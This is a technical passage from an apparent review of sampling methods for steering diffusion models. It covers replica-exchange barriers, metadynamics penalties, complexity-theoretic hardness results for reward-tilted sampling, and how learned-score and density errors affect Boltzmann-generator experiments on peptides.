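When the sampler chooses between even and odd pairs at random, the first 2 in the denominator becomes 2M. Both formulas assume that the run has converged and that the moves within each level make a sample's energy independent of its previous value. The second assumption rarely holds exactly, but the predictions were still useful in their tests when it failed.

The global barrier Λ is the limit of the summed swap rejection rates, Σ r_m, as the noise levels become dense. When the levels are closely spaced, this sum barely depends on where we place them, so adding levels spreads nearly the same total rejection over more swaps. As we add levels, the round-trip rate approaches 1/(2+2Λ) if we alternate between even and odd swaps, and zero if we choose between them at random.

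For a path that raises the tilting strength from 0 to λ, the rejection per unit of strength is half the average absolute difference in reward between two independent samples at that strength. In the shifted Gaussian this is 1/√π, or 0.56, at every strength, so the barrier Λ is 0.56λ. At λ = 3 the barrier is 1.7, and with many levels the sampler could complete a round trip every 5.4 iterations. The barrier grows in proportion to λ, whereas the number of samples that plain reweighting needs grows exponentially in λ². Under simplifying assumptions, Syed and colleagues show that Λ grows like the square root of the dimension and depends little on the number of modes.

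The formulas give the following numbers for Λ = 5 with equal rejection at every level:

| Swapping pairs of levels | Rejection per swap | Iterations per round trip, alternating | Iterations per round trip, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 62 | 72 |
| 10 | 50% | 22 | 40 |
| 30 | 17% | 14 | 72 |
| 100 | 5% | 12.5 | 211 |

For a fixed number of levels, the best arrangement gives every pair of neighboring levels the same rejection rate. To find it, Syed and colleagues run a short pilot, add up the observed rejection rates along the path, and move the levels so that each step accounts for an equal share of the total. With alternating swaps, adding levels never hurts, but each addition helps less. For a fixed number of processors, the optimum is about 2Λ pairs, with half of the swaps rejected, and any remaining processors are best used to run independent copies.

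The estimated barrier was between 0.4 and 13 for all but one of the 17 problems listed. The exception was the reconstruction of a family tree of cancer cells, a problem with 192,765 variables. Its barrier was 88, which allows at most one round trip per 178 iterations.

Path swaps can lower the barrier. On a ten-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians, Zhang and colleagues estimated it at 8.3 for classical swaps and 5.8 for swaps along five-step diffusion paths. With six levels, 100,000 iterations produced 17 round trips with classical swaps and 1,565 with path swaps. With 30 levels, classical swaps produced 1,888 and path swaps 4,334, but classical swaps made more round trips after adjusting for the extra computation that path swaps need. Path swaps therefore help most when there are too few levels for the barrier. CREPE takes its levels from the model's existing noise schedule, and He and colleagues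 leave tuning their spacing to future work.

A sampler can have a low rejection rate even when it has missed a mode. In the two-level example above, the sampler accepts nearly every swap while both levels hold broad-mode samples, but rejects about 98% of swaps once the clean level has found the narrow mode and settled in it. An estimate of Λ from a run that has missed a mode can therefore be far too low, much as the ESS can be too high.

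### A growing penalty on visited regions

Even a perfect sampler visits a rare state only as often as the target does. Omidi and colleagues' METALICA therefore combines CREPE with metadynamics, which changes the target as the run proceeds. The user supplies a collective variable φ(x), a number or short list of numbers that distinguishes the states of interest. In round k the target is

p(x) exp(−V_k(φ(x))),

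where the penalty V_k starts at zero. After each round, the method adds a small Gaussian hill to the penalty at every value of φ that the chain visited. The height of a hill is proportional to exp(−V/(γ−1)), where V is the penalty already present at that point and γ > 1 is a constant, so the penalty settles down over time. Each target is a reward tilt, with the negative penalty in place of λr, and it differs only slightly from the one before. The samples at all levels therefore stay close to equilibrium and the run continues without a new burn-in.

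To recover averages under p, METALICA pools the samples from all rounds and weights each one by

1 / Σ_k N_k exp(f_k − V_k(φ(x))),

where N_k is the number of samples in round k and f_k is minus the logarithm of that round's normalising constant, estimated from the same samples. This is the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a standard estimator in chemistry. It never needs the model's density, which cancels.

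Omidi and colleagues validated METALICA on two equally wide Gaussian modes, one of them ten million times rarer than the other. A set of 100,000 ordinary draws has a 1% chance of containing a sample from the rare mode. METALICA drew 100,000 samples in 1,000 rounds with γ = 10. At this setting, the penalty eventually cancels nine tenths of the free energy difference between the modes, so the rare mode is only about five times rarer than the common one under the final biased target.

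*Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* (Xie, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents the SMC counterpart, MetaDiff, developed at Microsoft. MetaDiff grows the penalty in the same way but draws a fresh weighted batch from noise after every update. It was tested on a double well whose second minimum holds roughly one sample in a million. Ordinary sampling never reached that minimum in 111,000 draws. MetaDiff, with 17,700 samples per batch, found it after the second batch and immediately gave an accurate estimate of the free energy difference.

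MetaDiff, an SMC method, found no unfolded structures of the protein 1BTA, while METALICA produced hundreds on the same budget. Both methods used 40 rounds of 150 samples, and 150 is a very small batch for SMC. The comparison also covers only one random seed, and the two methods used different numerical solvers and guidance strengths. The result is good evidence that replica exchange can reach a rare state with little memory, but MetaDiff might well unfold the protein with larger batches.

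A strong bias can also make the weights degenerate, even with larger batches. In a related test on 26 proteins with a fixed bias, Xie and colleagues excluded five for this reason. The unfolded shapes of these five were so varied that steering pushed the samples into regions where the model has very low density.

Both methods depend on the choice of φ. In ordinary molecular simulation, φ also has to capture the molecule's slow motions, because the simulation can get stuck behind barriers that φ does not describe. Xie and colleagues argue that diffusion sampling relaxes this requirement, since each sample starts from noise. But if a rare state and a common one share the same value of φ, the penalty affects both equally, so the rare state remains just as rare relative to the common one.

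METALICA measures the model's landscape, so its free energy difference for 1BTA describes how often BioEmu would generate an unfolded structure. If BioEmu's stability for this protein is wrong, a longer run makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

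## Targets that no efficient sampler can reach

SMC converges to the target as the number of particles grows, but this guarantee doesn't bound how many particles are needed. For some targets the number is impractically large, and no other algorithm does much better, even with the exact score at every noise level.

We call a sampler efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the dimension d, as it does for ordinary diffusion sampling. A family of targets is computationally hard if an efficient sampler for all of them would give an efficient solution to a problem that researchers believe has none. Nobody has proved these beliefs, so all the hardness theorems are conditional on them.

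### Hiding a one-way function in the data

A one-way function f maps a bit string b to another string f(b). Computing f(b) is fast, but no efficient algorithm can recover a matching input from f(b), except with negligible probability. Much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal et al., 2024) uses one to build a distribution that is easy to sample from, but hard to sample from once conditioned.

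The obvious construction takes pairs (b, f(b)) with b random as the data. Drawing a pair is easy, while drawing b given f(b) means inverting f. But at moderate noise levels many pairs contribute to the score, and computing it may itself be hard. The example would then show only that no diffusion model can learn this distribution. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by storing the two strings differently:

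1. Each bit of b becomes a Gaussian coordinate centred at +R or −R, where R is large.
2. Each bit of f(b) becomes a coordinate from a standard Gaussian confined to a fine grid of spacing ε. If the bit is −1, the whole grid shifts by ε/2.

Noise much wider than ε blurs the grid, so both bit values look like the same smooth Gaussian and all coordinates are nearly independent. When the noise is much narrower than R, a network can read b from the signs of the first coordinates, compute f(b) and return the score for that one string. The two ranges overlap, so a network of moderate size can approximate the score accurately at every noise level, and unconditional sampling is fast.

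Now suppose we measure the grid coordinates with noise well below ε. The measurement shows which grid each coordinate lies on, and so reveals f(b). In a correct conditional sample, the signs of the first coordinates must give a b that f maps to this value. We can therefore invert f at any string z by making up a measurement that encodes z, running the conditional sampler and reading the signs.

This conditional distribution is a reward tilt with λ = 1 and r(x) = −‖Ax − y‖²/(2η²), where A selects the measured coordinates, y is the measurement and η is its noise level. If one-way functions exist, sampling from it takes longer than any power of d. If some of them take exponential time to invert, the sampling time is exponential in the number of measurements m. No general method can then do much better than rejection sampling, which draws from the model, keeps x with probability exp(r(x)), and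 needs roughly (C/η)^m draws for a constant C. Gupta and colleagues note that SMC then needs more than polynomially many particles. The measurements are typical for this model, so the difficulty does not come from conditioning on a rare event.

### Magnets and tilted transport

*Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) gives a simpler argument, using a distribution whose score has an exact formula. Let p be uniform over the corners of a hypercube, so that each coordinate is independently +1 or −1. At noise variance s², the denoiser returns tanh(x_i/s²) for coordinate i. Tilting p by exp(−½ xᵀQx), for a symmetric matrix Q, gives an Ising model, the standard model of a magnet, in which Q determines which pairs of spins tend to agree.

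For these models, if the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q may exceed 2, no efficient sampler works for every Q unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems believed to be hard. Weaker evidence suggests that this limit is 1. Below 1, a Markov chain that updates one spin at a time samples efficiently. Bruna and Han also show that the problem stays hard when narrow Gaussians replace the corners, so the hardness does not come from p being discrete.

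Their own method, tilted transport, handles the favourable cases. If a measurement is simply the clean sample plus Gaussian noise, it is already a noised sample. Starting the unguided reverse process from it, at the matching noise level, draws from the conditional distribution exactly. For a general Q, we can look for a tilt Q_s of the noised data from which the unguided process leads to the desired target. Denoising averages the factor exp(−½ xᵀQ_s x) over Gaussian noise of variance s², which widens it, so the two matrices must satisfy

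Q⁻¹ = Q_s⁻¹ + s² I.

An eigenvalue q of Q therefore becomes q/(1 − s²q), and we can raise s² up to one over the largest eigenvalue of Q. If Q has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 and s² = 0.9, the new eigenvalues are 10 and 0.91. The sampler first draws from this new target, then denoises without guidance. The new target is easier to sample because the noise has smoothed the data distribution and the quadratic factor is sharper.

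If the new target has a single, sufficiently curved peak, Langevin steps sample it quickly. For Ising models, Bruna and Han prove that this happens whenever the eigenvalue gap is below 1, the same limit as above, though their result is for continuous time. For Gaussian mixtures, it happens when the measurement is either very noisy or very precise. In tests on mixtures of 25 Gaussians in 20 to 80 dimensions, plain Langevin sampling was accurate only for precise measurements. Tilted transport made it accurate at both extremes and reduced the error in between. Tilted transport helps less with tasks such as filling in missing parts of an image, because the eigenvalue of an unmeasured direction starts at zero and stays there.

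### Why linear rewards are easy

For a linear reward, the exact guidance has a closed form whatever the data distribution is. Let the reward times its strength be θ·x for a fixed vector θ, and add noise of variance s² without rescaling the data. Given a noisy state x, the clean samples x_0 of the tilted distribution have density proportional to

p(x_0) exp(θ·x_0 − ‖x − x_0‖²/(2s²)).

Completing the square turns the exponent into

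−‖(x + s²θ) − x_0‖²/(2s²) + terms without x_0.

This is the distribution of clean samples that the untilted model would infer from the noisy state x + s²θ. The denoiser of the tilted distribution at x is therefore the original denoiser at x + s²θ. With the usual rescaling, the shift is σ_t²θ/a_t and the tilted score is

θ/a_t + s_t(x + σ_t²θ/a_t).

For the shifted Gaussian, with s_t(x) = −x and θ = λ, this gives −x + a_t λ, as it should.

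In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) use this identity to prove that an efficient sampler exists for every linear reward, provided that the data are bounded and the scores are exact. The sampler needs no particles or weights. They later found the result implicit in *GLASS Flows* (2025), which also calls the original denoiser at a transformed point. The shifted Gaussian at λ = 3 is an easy target, so plain reweighting failed there because of the method.

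### Quadratic rewards

Adding one squared term to the reward can make sampling hard. Moitra and colleagues show this with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of integers w_1, …, w_d can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let p again be uniform over the corners of the hypercube, where the sign of x_i assigns w_i to a group, and let the reward be −(d+5)(w·x)². A balanced split has reward 0, so its weight is 1. For any other split, |w·x| is at least 1, so the weight is at most e^{−(d+5)}. There are at most 2^d unbalanced splits, so their total weight is less than 0.01. If a balanced split exists, the tilt therefore puts more than 99% of its probability on balanced splits. A sampler for this tilt would solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard, even though the reward depends on x only through w·x.

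The integers must be exponentially large, because standard methods solve the puzzle quickly when the integers are small. The theorem therefore does not rule out a sampler whose running time grows with the size of the reward's coefficients, though Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists. With m = 1, the bound for rejection sampling is about C/η draws, so a single measurement of moderate precision is easy if its outcome is typical.

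Positive squares are easier. Write the reward as ½‖Lx‖², where L has k rows, so that the reward depends on k directions. The Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, a device from physics, replaces the square with an average of linear terms:

exp(½‖Lx‖²) = E_z[exp(z·Lx)], with z a standard Gaussian in k dimensions.

The tilt is therefore a mixture of linear tilts. The sampler draws z with density proportional to exp(−½‖z‖²) E_p[exp(z·Lx)], then samples the linear tilt with θ = Lᵀz. To draw z, it estimates the expectation at every point of a k-dimensional grid, raising each linear tilt from zero in small stages. The running time is exponential in k but polynomial in d and the size of L. Positive quadratics with many directions are also hard, because they can encode the problem of splitting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them.

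Alternately drawing z given x and x given z would avoid the grid, but the samples can get stuck near one mode. If p has modes at u and −u, a positive z favours the mode at u, and a sample there makes the next z positive again.

A tilt by the exponential of a negative square can't be written as a mixture of exponentials of linear functions, because the logarithm of such a mixture is always convex. But the tilt is easy when the negative square is equally strong in every direction. *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions* (McDonald, 2026) shows that tilting by exp(θ·x − ½c‖x‖²) amounts to calling the original denoiser at a different point and lowering the noise variance from s² to s²/(1 + cs²). This agrees with tilted transport, where the difficult range disappears when all eigenvalues are equal.

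### Other rewards and other penalties

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, extend the mixture idea to any convex reward that depends on k directions and has bounded slope. They lay tangent planes to the reward at the points of a grid and combine m of them into a smooth function

G = 1 + log Σ_i exp(tangent_i),

which is never below the reward and exceeds it by at most 1 + log m. Tilting by exp(G) gives a mixture of m linear tilts, and rejection sampling corrects the difference, accepting at least about one proposal in 2.7m. The number of tangents is at most (1 + 4LR)^k, where L is now the largest slope, including λ, and R is the radius of the region. For LR = 10, this bound is 1,681 in two dimensions and about 10¹⁶ in ten.

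They also consider replacing the KL penalty behind the reward tilt with c times the squared Wasserstein distance. The best distribution then comes from drawing x from p and moving it to the point y that maximises r(y) − c‖x − y‖². Finding y is a convex optimisation problem when the reward is concave, so sampling becomes easy for negative-square rewards, for which the reward tilt has no efficient sampler.

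| Reward | KL penalty (reward tilt) | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Easy | Easy |
| Negative square in one direction | Can be hard | Easy |
| Positive squares in a few directions | Easy | Easy |
| Positive squares in many directions | Can be hard | Can be hard |

But the two penalties lead to different targets. One of their examples has equal modes at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward −0.15(x−2)². The reward tilt reduces the left mode's share from 50% to about 11% and moves its centre to −1.5. With c = 0.15, the Wasserstein version keeps the share at 50% but moves the left mode's centre to 0, where the original density is only about 3% of its peak. A user who needs samples plausible under the model would not want this result.

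### Internal guidance

The linear identity holds exactly for an exact denoiser, but a trained network is reliable only near the noisy states it was trained on. When a_t = 0.01, a tilt of θ = 3 shifts the input by about 300, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) therefore changes the training.

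Their method works on strings of +1s and −1s. They append a binary reward to each training example as an extra coordinate, so that tilting by the reward becomes a linear tilt along that coordinate. Generation denoises the string and its reward together, and the sampler applies the tilt only by shifting the network's input. Since all such strings have the same norm, the quadratic terms in the denoiser cancel, and any shifted input can be rescaled to a standard norm with an adjusted noise level. During training, they randomly rescale the coordinates, often enlarging the reward coordinate, to prepare the network for the uneven inputs that a tilt produces.

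This method does not avoid the hardness theorems, because the network has to learn the joint distribution of strings and rewards. For a hard reward, learning that distribution can itself be hard, as it was in the first attempt with pairs (b, f(b)). The method also needs the reward at training time, so it does not apply to an image generator that has already been trained.

On 4×4 Sudoku, 3,000 valid samples from the network covered 287 of the 288 valid grids. The grids appeared with significantly uneven frequencies, whereas samples drawn with the exact denoiser passed the same uniformity test. On 9×9 Sudoku with a tilt strength of 3, 95% of samples should have been valid grids, but the network reached 87%. The same network could also complete puzzles by treating the given cells as a further linear tilt. With 11 of the 81 cells given, 80% of samples were valid grids that kept those cells.

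### What the theorems mean for images and molecules

The hardness results rule out an efficient sampler that is guaranteed to work for every data distribution and every reward of a given type, but they do not show that any particular image generator or protein model is hard to steer. The hard examples contain a cipher or a number puzzle, and there is no obvious reason why photographs would contain either. Gupta and colleagues observe that approximate conditional samplers seem to work fairly well in practice, and conclude that a theory explaining their success has to assume something about the data.

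Lee, Xu and Chi (2026), in *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery*, prove that guided Langevin steps, taken while the noise level falls, sample a sparse signal given a small number of noisy linear measurements in polynomial time. They assume that most of the signal's coordinates are zero and the rest are Gaussian. The result covers many kinds of measurement and tolerates small score errors, but the bound on the number of steps grows like the sixth power of the dimension, so it is far from a practical running time.

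Some targets are hard to sample even though nobody contrived them to be. Bruna and Han cite results showing that, for magnets with random interactions, samplers whose output varies smoothly with Q fail once the eigenvalue gap exceeds 4. A molecule with a rugged energy could be hard in a similar way, though none of these theorems covers that case. In the worst cases, asking for only one good sample doesn't make the problem easier, because one correct sample is enough to invert the one-way function or solve the partition puzzle.

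The hardness results for Ising models and quadratic rewards are strong because they hold even when the sampler has exact scores. The positive results for linear, quadratic and convex rewards are weaker because they also assume exact scores. A trained score has a small average error on the model's own noisy samples, but Moitra and colleagues point out that a tilted sampler may follow quite different paths, where the errors can be much larger.

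## Errors in the learned model

A strong tilt moves samples into regions where training data are rare. A learned score can be badly wrong there and still have a small average error over the training data. In the shifted Gaussian example at λ = 3, suppose the learned score is perfect below x = 3 and off by 1 above it. Only one training sample in 741 lies above 3, so the average squared error over the training data is 0.00135. Half of the tilted samples lie above 3, so the average squared error over them is 0.5, 370 times as large. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* found that in such regions, errors in the learned score outweigh the approximations of simple inference-time methods.

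### Which errors more particles can remove

More particles reduce Monte Carlo error, but a sampler built on a learned model has other errors. Score error is the difference between the learned gradient and the true one. Step-size error comes from taking finite steps, and only more steps reduce it. Density error occurs when a sampler uses a network to estimate log p_t itself and the estimates are wrong.

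For a reward tilt, errors from the learned score and the step size make the sampler converge to a tilt of the wrong p as the number of particles N grows. For annealing, these errors also affect the weights, and increasing N does not remove them.

In molecular simulation, sampling can correct for errors in the learned model because chemists usually know the target's energy function. If the final weights include the true energy, model error makes the weights less even but no longer changes the distribution that the weighted samples converge to. Enough particles would then correct the result, though the number needed may be impractical. An image generator has no such external energy, so p can only be defined as the model's own distribution.

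A density can be badly wrong even when its score is almost perfect. For two Gaussian modes of unit width at −5 and 5, changing their shares from 50:50 to 90:10 changes the score only near zero, where there are hardly any data. Averaged over the equal mixture, the squared change is about 0.000015, compared with about 1 for the squared score itself. This weakness of score-based training is called mode blindness. Ordinary generation can still get the shares right, because the modes overlap at high noise and the score there does depend on the shares. A network for log p_t must also represent the shares correctly at low noise, where getting them wrong barely increases the training loss.

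### Exact and learned models on the same targets

Grenioux and Noble measured the effect of these errors by running the same samplers with exact and with learned models. They studied Boltzmann generators, which combine a generative model with a Monte Carlo correction towards a known density. Their target is not tilted, so a perfect sampler would reproduce the data distribution.

The first family of targets has two modes of unequal weight, with a separation parameter of 1 in 128 dimensions, 5 in 64 dimensions and 10 in 16 dimensions. The second family has 4, 16 or 64 unequal modes in 32 dimensions. The experiments covered SMC, replica exchange and annealed importance sampling, which is SMC without resampling, using 32 to 256 noise levels and eight runs of 8,192 samples. The main error measure was the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of samples along many one-dimensional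 projections.

The tempering path multiplies a power of the target by a power of a Gaussian and gradually shifts the exponents from one to the other. With exact densities, the plain diffusion path was more accurate than the tempering path for all three samplers over a wide range of noise levels, even though the tempering path had optimised spacing and the best number of levels for each test. The exception was annealed importance sampling with 16 and 64 modes, where the diffusion path matched the tempering path only when it had many noise levels. More levels generally helped SMC, but beyond some point they made replica exchange worse because samples had further to travel.

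The next test added denoising moves between levels. A first-order move draws from a Gaussian with the correct mean and a fixed variance, and needs only the score. These moves did not improve on the plain diffusion path for SMC or annealed importance sampling, and they brought only marginal gains for replica exchange. A second-order move also uses the matrix of second derivatives of log p_t. If one noising step multiplies a sample by a and adds noise of variance v, the correct covariance of the reverse step is

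[v I + v² ∇² log p_t(x)] / a².

A calculation for a Gaussian mode suggests why the fixed variance does so badly. If the mode's variance is 10v and a is close to 1, the correct variance is about 9% smaller than v. In 128 dimensions, this mismatch lowers the ESS fraction to about 59% in a single step, and the sampler takes dozens of steps. Second-order moves greatly improved results with all three samplers, and SMC needed only 64 levels to reach its best accuracy.

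Second derivatives are rarely available for a trained network, so Grenioux and Noble also propose deterministic moves along the noise-free equation. With velocity V and step h, each move solves

x′ = x + h V((x + x′)/2)

by repeated substitution. Because the formula is symmetric in x and x′, the move back undoes the move forward exactly. The weights must include the change in volume, which the method estimates by differentiating the score along random directions. These moves came close to second-order accuracy at a small extra computational cost.

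Most of these gains disappeared when the models were learned. Grenioux and Noble trained energy networks, whose gradient supplies the score, with seven training losses and two architectures. They also added a non-Gaussian target in 16, 32 and 64 dimensions. The diffusion-based samplers performed almost identically, with or without denoising moves. They rarely beat tempering and were generally less accurate than the learned generator without correction.

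The most informative test, on the two-mode target in 64 dimensions, replaced the learned densities with exact ones but kept the learned scores. Accuracy improved substantially, which is direct evidence that density error was the main cause of the inaccuracy, at least for the more flexible architecture. The other architecture built the true energy into the network at t = 0, and its training often failed so badly that the scores were poor too.

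One-dimensional plots show that the learned densities are accurate at high noise but often give the modes the wrong weights at low noise, so the learned path has the same mode switching that makes tempering difficult. A loss that trains the network to predict a sample's noise level reduced the problem for distributions with two modes but worked poorly for those with 32.

### Correcting the weights with a known energy

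The Feynman–Kac correctors do not need a density network, but their weights are derived by assuming that the learned score belongs to densities that obey the noising equation, which is generally not true. Wen and colleagues distinguish two consequences. Path-tracking error means the weighted particles do not follow the intended path. Endpoint mismatch means the path ends at a tilt of the model's distribution instead of a tilt of the true distribution.

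Their Energy-based Feynman–Kac Corrector removes the first error by keeping all the terms in the weight. For any path q_t ∝ exp(−Φ_t), with drift −f_t − g_t² ∇Φ_t and noise g_t, the log weight grows per unit of generation time by

∂_tΦ_t − ∇·f_t + f_t·∇Φ_t − ½ g_t² ΔΦ_t + ½ g_t² ‖∇Φ_t‖².

If Φ_t = −β log p_t and p_t obeys the noising equation, most terms in the full formula cancel, leaving the earlier annealing weight. The formula also holds without these assumptions, but it requires computing the value of Φ_t, so the diffusion model must output an energy E_θ(x,t).

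To remove the endpoint mismatch, the method gradually adds the difference between the true energy E and the learned one:

Φ_t(x) = β E_θ(x,t) − u_t(x) + β κ_t [E(x) − E_θ(x,0)].

Here κ_t rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at clean data, and u_t is again the log twist. At t = 0 the learned energy cancels, leaving exactly βE − λr. For the harder systems, the sampler evaluates the true energy near the denoised estimate, because atoms in a noisy configuration can overlap and produce very large energies.

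The method estimates the Laplacian ΔΦ_t along random directions. The estimate is unbiased, but exponentiating it inflates the weight by a factor of about exp(v/2), where v is the variance of the noise in the log weight. Wen and colleagues compensate by subtracting half the estimated variance from the log weight, though they needed this only for their largest molecule.

The table compares the full method with two versions that each correct one of the errors. Every version in the table also used DriftLite's variance-controlling drift.

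| Test and error measure | Earlier weights, true endpoint | Full weights, model's endpoint | Full weights, true endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, β = 2: average log-likelihood | 1.04 | 59.2 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian mixture, reward tilt: mean | 8.7 | 63.3 | 1.0 |
| Alanine dipeptide, 800 K to 300 K: backbone angles | unstable | 0.506 | 0.086 |
| Alanine dipeptide, 800 K to 300 K: energies | unstable | 0.466 | 0.024 |

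The 30-dimensional mixture had 40 modes, and Wen and colleagues simulated an inaccurate model by shifting the mode centres and inflating the noise variance. They kept the modes equally weighted in both the true and the perturbed mixture, so this test does not cover the incorrect mode weights that caused trouble for Grenioux and Noble. The peptide test is more convincing on this point, because its energy network was learned from data and the error in the shares of the main shapes fell from 0.166 to 0.005. The peptide errors are total variation distances between histograms.

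The peptide model was also poor before any cooling, with an energy histogram 0.673 away from the reference at its own temperature of 800 K. On the same cooling task, He et al. came close to the corrected result using only the learned model, so a better model may need much less correction.

The largest test estimated free energies for alanine tetrapeptide, which has 42 atoms and three slow backbone angles. Conventional umbrella sampling, which runs simulations held near successive values of one angle, got stuck along the other two. The corrected diffusion sampler also controlled only one angle, but it closely matched a reference simulation that biased all three. This run used a hand-designed correction schedule κ_t.

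Correcting the endpoint took between 1.1 and 3.6 times as long as using the model's own endpoint. The sampler needs no retraining when β or the reward changes, but most pretrained generators output only a score, so a user would first have to train an energy-based model.

### Training hot and cooling in stages

*Progressive Inference-Time Annealing of Diffusion Models for Sampling from Boltzmann Densities* goes further and retrains the model at every temperature. The method, PITA, starts hot because simulation is easier there. In a simulation of 50 million steps, alanine dipeptide spent 5.8% of the time outside its main mode at 1200 K, 1.0% at 556 K and none at 300 K. PITA repeats a short cycle:

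1. Train a score network and an energy network on samples from the current temperature.
2. Use SMC to anneal the model to the next lower temperature.
3. Continue training both networks on the new samples.

The energy network defines the annealing path, and the weights remain valid for this path even if the energy network is inconsistent with the score network. The energy network is trained on the score network's gradients and, at t = 0, on the true energy, which is called energy pinning. In the dipeptide's last cooling step, removing energy pinning raised the energy error from 1.54 to 4.71, while removing resampling raised it only to 1.61. Resampling had more effect on the backbone angles, where removing it raised the error from 0.270 to 0.363.

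PITA cooled the dipeptide from 1200 K to 756 K, 556 K and finally 300 K, with exponents β of 1.59, 1.36 and 1.85. Compared with a diffusion model trained directly on a 300 K simulation with the same number of energy evaluations, PITA had less than half the energy error, but the KL divergence of its backbone angles was almost four times as large.

For the larger alanine tripeptide, varying the size of the temperature jump shows a trade-off. The last row uses the standard schedule, and all errors are Wasserstein distances at 300 K before any further simulation.

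| Temperatures (K) | Energy error | Backbone angle error |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 → 300 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| 1200 → 756 → 300 | 17.1 | 0.75 |
| 1200 → 756 → 556 → 300 | 40.2 | 0.62 |
| 1200 → 756 → 556 → 408 → 300 | 86.3 | 0.65 |

The single large jump gave the best energies but lost modes, so the energy histogram again looked good despite a collapse. Smaller jumps kept the modes, but each round trained on slightly wrong samples from the round before, and the energy errors accumulated. A short molecular dynamics run on the final samples reduced the energy error from 86.3 to 2.6, but required about 30 million extra energy evaluations. Such a run can repair slightly strained bonds but is too short to find a missing mode, so the smaller jumps seem the better choice here. The dipeptide was less sensitive, and skipping temperatures mainly worsened its energies.

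### Replacing the divergence with a learned density

PITA's weights contain the divergence ∇·s_t, which is computationally intensive to calculate at every step of every path. *Scalable Inference-Time Annealing with Surrogate Likelihood Estimators* (Peñaherrera, Aggarwal and Koes, 2026) avoids this calculation. Its method, SITA, uses a flow model and applies the weights only once per temperature, after generation.

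To cool the flow by an exponent β, SITA divides the variance of the starting noise by β and leaves the velocity field unchanged. This is exact for Gaussian data but approximate in general. For example, suppose a one-dimensional distribution has two well-separated modes of equal width, with 10% and 90% of the probability. At β = 1.36, the smaller mode's share should fall to 4.8%, but with the shrunken noise it falls only to 6.8%.

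An energy network then learns the density q of the cooled flow's samples. It is trained with both score matching and a loss for telling noise levels apart, a combination meant to determine the density's values as well as its slope. SITA weights each sample by exp(−E(x)/kT)/q(x), limits the largest 1% of the weights, resamples, and continues training the flow on the resampled set.

If the flow's true density is ρ, the weighted samples converge to a distribution proportional to

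(ρ(x)/q(x)) exp(−E(x)/kT).

If the network assigns a mode half its true density, that mode gets twice the weight it should have relative to the others. More samples do not correct this, because the weights use the true energy but the wrong proposal density.

Peñaherrera and colleagues started from 1200 K and cooled both peptides in four steps. They report these errors at 300 K:

| Molecule | Method | KL divergence of backbone angles | Energy error | Backbone angle error |
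|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dipeptide | PITA | 4.77 | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| Dipeptide | SITA | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Tripeptide | PITA, with extra simulation | 1.21 | 2.57 | 0.52 |
| Tripeptide | SITA | 0.36 | 1.93 | 0.80 |

SITA improves the energies and the KL divergence but not the Wasserstein distance between backbone angles, which suggests that the proportions of samples in each mode are still somewhat wrong. Cooling took 0.8 million energy evaluations, compared with 50 million for the initial hot simulation. An appendix gives the temperature of the training data as 300 K, which is probably a misprint, since 300 K is the target temperature and training on data from it would defeat the purpose of the test.

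The ESS fraction was between 13% and 27% for the dipeptide but only 4.5% to 7.4% for the tripeptide. At the lowest value, 200,000 generated samples had an effective sample size of about 9,000. Leaving out the divergence reduces the computation per step, but the drop between these two small molecules suggests that the ESS fraction may be even lower for larger ones.

Weighting and resampling the final tripeptide samples one more time lowered the energy error to 0.68, but it reduced diversity and so raised the KL divergence of the angles from 0.36 to 0.99. Applying fifty rounds of an accept-or-reject test instead, with new proposals from the flow, improved both measures relative to the original samples, giving an energy error of 1.00 and a KL divergence of 0.31. The test uses q in place of the flow's true density, so it converges to the same biased distribution as weighting does.

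Peñaherrera and colleagues also found a flaw in one of PITA's evaluations, which compares samples along the molecule's slowest motions. The reference was the first 10,000 frames of a simulation, and these frames missed some modes, so a collapsed model could score well. Spreading the reference frames evenly over the simulation reduced SITA's error on the tripeptide from 0.31 to 0.18. They did not recompute PITA's error with the evenly spread frames, so this measure cannot yet rank the two methods.

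## How the samplers compare in experiments

The ranking of samplers in a test often depends on the metric. Some metrics compare energies, some compare sample positions, and some use only rewards, but all of them can miss serious failures.

### What the metrics miss

A sampler can lose modes and still reproduce the energy histogram, as the RNE tests showed. Ren and colleagues report another example with DW-4, the four-particle double-well system, which they cooled from temperature 1 with β = 2. The Wasserstein distance between energy histograms was 0.054 for guidance without weights and 0.053 for DriftLite, but the sliced Wasserstein distance between configurations was 0.833 for guidance and 0.048 for DriftLite.

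Average log-likelihood has the same weakness. On a 30-dimensional mixture annealed with β = 3, the average for guided SMC differed from the reference by only 0.7, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 3.9 among correct samples. But guided SMC's sliced Wasserstein distance was 18.3, compared with 0.69 for DriftLite. The modes of this mixture all have the same shape and weight, so samples concentrated in a few of them still have likelihoods typical of correct samples.

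Samples can have a small position error but a large energy error. Ren and colleagues also cooled LJ-13, the cluster of 13 Lennard-Jones particles, with β = 2. DriftLite without resampling had a smaller position error than guided SMC (0.135 against 0.423) but a much larger energy error (21.3 against 4.3). Moving two particles 10% closer together hardly changes their coordinates, but it multiplies the repulsive part of their energy by 3.5.

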